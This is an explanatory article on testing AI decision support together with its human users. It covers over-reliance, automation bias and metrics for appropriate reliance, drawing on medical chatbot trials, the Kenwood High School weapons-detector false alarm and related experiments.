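# Testing AI decision support with the people who use it: over-trust, displayed uncertainty and time pressure

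## Why test the person and the AI together?

AI decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. The advice might be a risk score next to a patient's record, a flag on a security camera's image or an answer in a chat window. An arrangement in which a person must decide or approve before the output takes effect is called a human in the loop. It is appealing because the person can notice when the software gets something wrong. The usual tests cover only the software. Developers give a model a set of questions with known answers and count the ones it gets right, which doesn't measure whether a person would notice the wrong ones.

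In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a trial that measured the difference. They tested large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) both alone and when used by ordinary people with a medical problem to sort out.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group could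 use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each of at most two scenarios, participants chose a response and listed the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

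The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favoured long answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of response is a fairer comparison because everyone picked one of five options. The gap there was 12 points or a little more, though for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The comparison with the control group is also fair, because people wrote both sets of answers.

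Some of the models' knowledge never reached the conversation. A relevant condition came up in only 65.7% of the chats with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, though in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

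More was lost when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' own judgment added very little.

The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions, and compared the models' scores with users' results on each scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question supplies the facts and a short list of answers, but a person with a stomach ache has to work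 out which facts are worth mentioning.

Simulated patients, a cheap substitute for human participants, were not much more useful. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with the full scenario and instructions to talk like a layperson. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its choices of response were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted how well real people chose a response, and were unrelated to how well they named conditions.

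The same mismatch appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had online workers answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The usual way of scoring the benchmark, in which the model replies with a single letter, differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer in free text halved that difference. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but less than 10 points higher when people used them. Users left details out of their questions, which hurt GPT-4o's results, but they also caught some mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. The results for simulated users were more encouraging. Training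 a simulator on part of the study's real conversations raised its correlation with real people's results on new questions by 22 to 26 points, although this method still requires a study with real people first.

The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested, so its percentages do not describe a current chatbot. Its participants were also not ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users will. A newer model might well ask better follow-up questions. There is some evidence that newer products still have trouble. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the system recommended a check within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the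 cases that belonged in an emergency department. This shows a fault in the model's advice, but not what people would have done with it. Professional training does not guarantee that people will use a model well either. In a trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors without it, and well below GPT-4 alone.

### From a camera image to a police call

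A medical chat involves only a person and a chatbot, while workplaces add more people and more screens. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student holding a bag of Doritos set off a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The alarm went through all the stages (input, model, display, the user's reading, decision and action), and police handcuffed and searched the student.

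The input was a camera image of the student holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", as he told the local station WBAL in an interview that CNN reported. Inputs can be ambiguous, like this one, incomplete, like the opening messages in the medical trial, or slanted. In the ChatGPT Health evaluation, when family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation rose almost twelvefold (with a wide margin of error, from about four to 37), and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. Doctors fix such problems by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

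The model belonged to Omnilert, a weapons-detection system connected to more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools. At 7:04 p.m. it issued an alert for a possible gun. Ordinary accuracy tests are designed to catch wrong outputs like this one. People disagreed afterwards about how bad the mistake was. According to The Baltimore Banner, an Omnilert spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun, but the student thought it looked like a bag of chips when an officer showed it to him.

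The display is what the system shows, to whom and in what form. At Kenwood, the alert went to trained safety staff, who have to validate it before anyone notifies the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06, so the human review worked. But the system also sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators, purely for their awareness, and the school's principal knew of the alert. A display can fail by hiding the system's uncertainty or burying a warning in clutter, but here it failed by showing an alarm to someone who had no part in judging it.

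The principal did not know that the reviewers had cleared the alert, so at 7:17 she reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, although the district expects administrators to deal with its central security staff. It is unclear whether she ever saw the cancellation notice. Her decision is hard to fault, given what she believed. In other cases, the user understands the advice but gives it the wrong weight.

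It was after school hours, so the resource officer called the local precinct, and the first police officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out that the source was software and that three people had already rejected its output. People often leave out doubts about advice when they pass it on, and the person who finally acts on it may know the least about where it came from.

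An accuracy test of Omnilert would have recorded one false alarm that evening, while a test that included its reviewers would have recorded a success. Finding the fault requires a workflow test, which tests the model, its display, its users and their working conditions together and scores the resulting decisions. The county announced clearer lines of communication and annual training with reminders about what the alerts are for, but no change to who receives the alerts.

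### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The principal's phone call is not evidence that she trusted the system too much. She may have thought Omnilert was mediocre and called anyway, because the consequences of ignoring a real gun are so serious. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they need a record of what people did.

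Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See give examples of both that predate current AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

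Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue take the place of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A user may also search carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, or have no independent evidence to search.

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation, where computers took over navigation and fault detection long before chatbots became common. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits through simulated flights that gave them chances to make automation-related errors. They described the bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described a broader set of problems with automation. They called over-reliance misuse and neglect of a useful system disuse, and they traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers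 often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is, and if real events are very rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector. Their last category, abuse, covered designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people left operating it.

The aviation researchers distinguished two kinds of error, a distinction the field still uses. An omission error is a failure to act because no alert came. A commission error is following a wrong cue without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced many errors of both kinds. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters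 told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (omission errors), while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

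The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A questionnaire about trust would have shown mild scepticism, even though they followed most of the wrong instructions they got. They still handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without the aid. An average score can therefore rise while people start making a new kind of mistake, and whether the aid is worth using depends on which events it gets wrong. Missing a waypoint in this experiment had no consequences, and the participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the result does not give an error rate for trained pilots.

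### Advice before or after the user's own judgment

Skitka's aid gave its advice while the students were still working out what was happening. Other systems advise only after the user has reached a view, as a second opinion. Advice that comes first can influence where a person looks and what they consider, and it leaves no record of what they would have decided without it. When the person commits to an answer first, an experimenter can see whether the advice changed that answer and whether the change improved it. Several measures of reliance require that initial answer.

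In a study by Chang and colleagues, some workers answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot, while others used the chatbot from the start. GPT-4o led the weaker model by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and by 5 points among those who answered alone first. People who already have an answer may rely less on the model, making its quality matter less to the result, but a 4-point difference is weak evidence for this.

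Sánchez would like doctors to work in the second-opinion style: form a hypothesis, then consult the system, treat its output as one item of evidence and verify any disagreement. He offers this as a conceptual ideal and has no trial showing that it works. Chang and colleagues also ran into a practical problem. Asking people to answer first gives cleaner data, but it may also change how they use the AI, and many people ordinarily go straight to the chatbot. A study that makes radiologists write down their own reading first is a poor guide to a clinic where the software marks the scan before they open it.

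## How is over-trust measured?

The easiest way to look for over-trust is to ask people how much they trust the system, but their answers may not match what they do. Skitka's students underrated their aid but followed most of its wrong instructions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as how much participants trusted the system or how confident they felt. The reviewers conclude that such ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on the system appropriately. Someone may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them, even if both are wrong.

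Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated their reliance on the AI higher did follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) lists earlier findings in which attitudes and behaviour did not match. In one, trust stayed level while reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty. In another, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. Even a perfect correlation would not make ratings a sufficient measure of over-reliance, because they cover the system in general and over-reliance happens on individual recommendations.

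Counting how often people follow the advice at least records behaviour. Eight of the 22 experiments reported an agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. Eight reported a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. Both rates ignore whether the AI was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the same agreement rate can accompany very different accuracy. If an AI is right in 66.7% of yes/no cases and people follow it equally often, their decisions are all correct when they follow it exactly when it is right, but only a third are correct when every recommendation they reject is right.

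Reliance is appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. To measure that, researchers need to know the right answers, and they need two rates instead of one:

- acceptance of right advice = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations
- acceptance of wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

The plainest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the matching measure of under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice is a rough measure of how well people distinguish the two. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported a rate of over-reliance, but only eight reported a rate of under-reliance. This imbalance is worrying because anything that makes people more suspicious of an AI will reduce over-reliance, even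 if their decisions get worse.

Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, mostly crowd workers, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews or solving logic puzzles. About a third simulated the AI instead of running a real one. The formulas apply to anyone, but researchers have much less experience using them on professionals doing their own jobs.

### Two groups with the same acceptance rate

In an invented example, customs officers decide whether each of 1,000 parcels contains something banned. An AI advises them on every parcel and is right on 800. Group A accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Group B accepts 84% of both. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

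| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 720 | 672 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | 120 | 168 |
| All advice accepted (of 1,000) | 840 | 840 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 200) | 80 | 32 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 704 |

Both groups accept 840 recommendations, so their agreement rates are identical, but group A decides 96 more cases correctly. Group B's officers reject right and wrong advice at the same rate, as they would if they chose at random, though a supervisor might mistake their rejections for healthy scepticism.

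Final accuracy can also mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a change to a system can raise accuracy solely by making people accept more of its recommendations. Suppose a new screen layout persuades group B to accept 94% of all advice, right or wrong. The group now gets 764 cases right instead of 704, although its officers are no better at spotting errors.

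Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that added written explanations to AI advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

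Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two kinds of loss that an accuracy score combines. People can follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, and they can fail to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't. The benchmark is the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. If Group B's officers can't tell good advice from bad, they should accept all of it, because the AI does better than they would alone. That would raise their correct decisions from 704 to 800 without their learning anything about parcels. To get beyond 800, they would have to learn to recognize the AI's mistakes.

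### When does the pair beat the AI alone?

Officers in Group A can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they are only as accurate as the AI because they caught 80 of its errors and introduced 80 new ones by rejecting good advice.

The general condition takes a few lines to derive. Call the AI's error rate e, the share of wrong advice that users reject w, and the share of right advice that they reject r. In a yes/no task, the pair is correct when the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

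accuracy of the pair = (1 − e) × (1 − r) + e × w

The AI alone is correct in 1 − e of cases. Subtracting that from the pair's accuracy leaves e × w − (1 − e) × r, so the pair does better than the AI alone only if

**e × w > (1 − e) × r**

A person improves on the AI only if the AI's error rate times the share of wrong advice rejected exceeds its accuracy rate times the share of right advice rejected. Schoeffer and colleagues' accounting gives the same condition, that correct overrides must outnumber mistaken ones. For group A, both products are 0.08, so it ties with the AI. For group B, the first product is 0.032 and the second is 0.128.

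Dividing both sides by e × r gives w ÷ r > (1 − e) ÷ e. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, users must be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The ratio must exceed nine at an error rate of 10%, and 19 at 5%.

In the 5% case, the AI gets 50 parcels wrong and 950 right. An officer who catches half of its errors gains 25 correct decisions, but rejecting 25 of the 950 correct recommendations (2.6%) would cancel that gain. If group A kept its old habits with this better model, it would catch 20 errors but reject 95 correct recommendations, leaving 875 correct decisions, compared with 950 for the AI alone. The officers would be as discerning as before, but they would have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject.

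This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly missed weapons, while wrongly overruling it only means opening a harmless parcel. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 1.9. Extra options raise the required ratio. On a five-step scale like the one in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, a user can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so each rejection is worth less.

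### What a recorded first answer adds

Acceptance rates are ambiguous even when researchers separate right advice from wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person who accepts right advice may have judged it well or may already have had the same answer in mind. Someone who accepts wrong advice may have given up the right answer because of it or may never have known the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide both before and after seeing the advice.

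They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. If the person and the AI agree from the start and the person sticks to that answer, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. Two rates remain, and both are higher when people use the advice well:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
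- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose group A's officers had first written down their own answers, and that these were right on 600 of the 800 parcels where the AI was right and 100 of the 200 where it was wrong. Suppose also that they never changed an answer that the AI confirmed. To match the totals in the table, they must have corrected 120 of their 200 wrong answers when the AI was right, which gives a relative AI reliance of 60%. They must also have kept 80 of their 100 right answers when the AI was wrong, which gives a relative self-reliance of 80%. So the officers accepted 60% of the wrong advice, but switched to it in only 20% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

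The 20 right answers that they gave up are negative consultations, cases in which wrong advice overturned a right first answer. Medical researchers often use these to measure automation bias, because the person had the right answer and lost it. The rate depends on the denominator, so anyone comparing published rates of over-reliance has to check which one the researchers used. Those 20 cases are 2% of all parcels, 10% of the wrong advice, 6.7% of the 300 disagreements and 20% of the cases in which a negative consultation was possible. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their appendix as negative consultations divided by all disagreements, which for group A would be 6.7%, while the share of wrong advice accepted is 60%.

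The two relative rates also miss some errors because they leave out the cases of initial agreement. On 100 parcels, the officer and the AI made the same mistake, and these parcels account for half of group A's 200 wrong decisions. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases deliberately to isolate the influence of the advice, but a hospital or a customs service would want to know about these shared mistakes.

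Researchers don't agree on how to classify such cases. Ten of the experiments in the review count a shared mistake as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and don't classify it. The remaining two label it "detrimental reliance", using a scheme designed to show whether technology dominates its users.

### Weight of advice

Many decisions are estimates, such as a price or a percentage, and people can move part of the way toward the AI's number. The standard measure for these is the weight of advice:

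weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a buyer values a used van at £4,000, the software suggests £6,000 and the buyer settles on £5,000. The buyer moved £1,000 of the £2,000 toward the suggestion, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person kept their original estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far an AI's estimates pull pathologists away from their own, cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average.

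The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the buyer finishes at £7,000, the weight is 1.5, and if the software's suggestion somehow drives the buyer down to £3,000, it is −0.5. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, can hide the true size of the effect. A normalised version avoids the problem by using absolute distances:

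normalised weight = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows the direction of the change. A buyer who stops short of the advice at £5,500 and one who overshoots it to £7,000 both score 0.75. A buyer who moves up slightly to £4,500 gets the same 0.25 as one who moves away from the advice to £3,000. The formula also still gives zero divided by zero if the software suggests £4,000 and the buyer stays there.

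Neither version accounts for whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.9 serves the buyer well if the van is worth £6,000 but costs them money if it is worth £4,000. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from buyers who all split the difference or from a group in which half copied the software and half ignored it. Researchers need to report the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice, and preferably show how it varies between people.

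### What it costs to ask first

Researchers can calculate how often people accept right and wrong advice from their final decisions and an answer key. To calculate relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, negative consultations and the weight of advice, they also need the answer each person gave before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected this initial answer in at least part of the experiment.

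Asking people for their own answer first may change how they use the AI, as Chang and colleagues noted. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that people may anchor on their first guess. They might then resist wrong advice that they would have accepted if they had seen it from the start. In that case, a two-step experiment would underestimate over-reliance in a workplace where people see the AI's advice immediately. It could also exaggerate under-reliance, since people may also keep their own wrong answers when the AI is right.

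Researchers can leave a gap between the two answers so that people are less likely to remember and defend the first. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, had their pathologists come back after two weeks. But some answers would change over that time even without advice, and some of that inconsistency will look like the influence of the AI. Researchers can also give the same cases to a separate group without the AI, as Skitka did. Comparing the groups shows the average effect of the advice without changing how the main group behaves, but it can't identify which individual answers the AI overturned.

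Usable cases are also scarce. Only 100 of group A's 1,000 parcels had a right first answer followed by wrong advice. A more accurate model would leave even fewer, which makes it hard to decide how large a study of a good model should be.

### Drafts, free text and code

All these formulas assume that the AI gives an answer someone can mark right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis call this a research gap, because text from a generative model often has no single correct version. Suppose a support agent receives a six-sentence draft reply, deletes one sentence, rewrites another and sends the rest. The agent has neither accepted nor rejected the draft. If one of the four untouched sentences gives the wrong refund amount, the agent has over-relied on the draft despite editing it. If the draft left out a warning the customer needed, there was no wrong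 recommendation to reject. A researcher could check the draft claim by claim and count the errors that survive, but would have to decide what counts as a claim and search separately for omissions.

Over-trust is even harder to measure when the work takes many exchanges with an AI. One programmer might ask for a whole application in one request, while another might ask for it piece by piece and check each part, and the two could finish with similar code. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much of the work the person hands over instead of how much of the output the person keeps.

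Their method starts from a recording of keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, which a language model turns into a list of steps. Another model picks out the steps that involved AI help and writes, for each, the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If n is the number of steps recorded and m is the number in the imagined version without AI, then

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a programmer takes 20 steps, four of them with AI help, and each of those four would have taken three steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken 16 + 12 = 28 steps, so the AI saved 8 steps and the score is 8 ÷ 28, or about 0.29.

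Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who each built a small web application with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was higher in that group, at 0.451 against 0.308 (p = 0.018). The share of AI-written code was also higher, at 0.152 against 0.052, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental load was almost the same in both groups.

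This result is promising but has some weak points. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed, so time pressure is not a reliable way to check the score. A much simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI help, also separated the groups (16.4% under the short limit and 9.7% under the long one, p = 0.03). It's not clear how much the imagined workflow adds beyond that share. Human raters found over 85% of a sample of the imagined steps plausible, but the steps describe an average person, so the score could be far too high for an expert who might have needed one step where the model wrote five.

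A high score isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance, either. The researchers asked each developer ten questions about how their own code worked. Across all 40, developers who offloaded more tended to understand their code slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers set aside a cluster of 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code well. They picked out that cluster after seeing the results, so the stronger figure needs a fresh test. Five of the 11 said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan. Those developers may have been learning from the tool, which is a good reason to use it heavily.

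The score also doesn't measure whether the code works. Two developers who hand the same share of their steps to the AI get the same score, even if one tests the result and the other delivers a bug that the AI introduced.

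## How often do people accept wrong advice, and does the pair beat the AI alone?

People follow some of the wrong advice in almost every experiment that deliberately includes it. How often depends on the task, how plausible the error is and what they would have answered without help, so the rate on one task does little to predict the rate on another.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan for their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted it, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations.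 For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, and the difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

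Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The loss was therefore probably larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation, but with only 22 doctors in each group, the exact figure is unreliable.

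It's less clear that automation bias was the cause. The protocol defines automation bias as the difference in scores between the two groups, which assumes that the whole loss occurred because the advice came from a machine. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A doctor who read the same mistaken paragraph in a referral letter might have done just as badly. Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so the results fit either explanation.

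Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a third group of doctors identical recommendations, errors included, but telling them that a colleague had written them. It would be evidence of automation bias if doctors did worse when they thought the errors came from an AI, whereas if they did equally badly, the problem would be misinformation in general. There is already a hint of the second result in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, which cites radiologists who relied on identical advice just as much when it was labelled as coming from an AI. A fourth group with no advice would show whether the planted errors made doctors worse than they would have been alone or only deprived them of help the other groups got.

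The patient is harmed in either case, but the remedy may differ. If doctors would have believed the same errors from any source, more training about language models may not help much, and hospitals would do better to make checking easier. A later paper from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tests cues about the AI's confidence as another remedy.

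Medical researchers had seen similar failures before chatbots. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which let the researchers choose where it would be wrong. Sánchez, who reviews experiments of this kind, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were incorrect. In the mammography experiment, accuracy fell even among the most experienced radiologists, though less than among their juniors.

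An older review estimated that negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a right answer, made up 6–11% of all consultations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because its denominator includes the many consultations in which the advice was right or the user did not have the right answer to begin with.

### How many of these errors would people have made anyway?

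Unlike the Pakistani trial, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments with and without AI. The study asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise connects a specific achievement to the student's effort, so "good job" alone doesn't qualify. Participants judged 20 responses without AI and further sets of 20 with verdicts from GPT-4, some with explanations. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, so four verdicts in each set were wrong.

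The table compares the set without AI with the set that showed only GPT-4's verdict.

| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Users' errors where the AI was wrong, without seeing its verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Users' errors where the AI was wrong, after seeing its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Users' errors where the AI was right, without seeing its verdict | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Users' errors where the AI was right, after seeing its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
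| Overall accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |

Tutors accepted 66.0% of GPT-4's wrong verdicts, but they also got 51.6% of such questions wrong when they saw no verdict, because the responses GPT-4 misjudged were hard for people too. The wrong advice raised the error rate by about 14 points for tutors and 22 points for online participants. Counting every accepted wrong verdict as over-reliance would overstate the AI's effect, since people were likely to make most of these errors anyway.

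Tutors were more likely to accept GPT-4's verdicts, right or wrong, when it gave written reasons. They accepted 75.0% of the wrong verdicts that came with reasons. The reasons barely changed overall accuracy but increased the time per judgment from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds.

The experiment may make the AI look slightly better than it would in practice. The researchers made its first five verdicts correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it, but a real system might make its worst mistake on its first day. Each person also saw only four wrong verdicts in a set, so the figures are much more reliable for groups than for individuals.

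### Answers that people would not otherwise have given

The tutoring experiment required everyone to give a verdict, so it couldn't show whether AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know" and ask someone else. In many jobs, that is the best response to a hard case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants who could always decline to answer.

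The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, so sensible use of a good tool can't explain why people deferred to it.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with answers recorded in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as search summaries now do, and the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

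People with AI declined fewer questions and made many more mistakes. In the third numbered study, among groups not paid for accuracy, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. People with AI gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, and to some they would have answered correctly alone. In the one study that asked about confidence, AI also raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

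Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing for saying "I don't know". They asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, in the third study) and ignored more of it. But they still said "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions when AI was available, compared with 41% when it wasn't. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no evidence of this in any of the three studies that tested it.

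These questions were chosen to draw wrong answers from the AI, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, got many of them right and consistently failed only on the hardest. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. With a reliable AI, answering more questions would often be right. But people may carry the habit over to questions on which the AI is guessing, and its tone does little to help them notice when it is.

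### When the outcomes contradict the AI

The film fans could not find out that the AI was wrong. Doctors often see what happens to their patients, so they might stop trusting a bad system after enough unexpected outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 223 physicians in two experiments.

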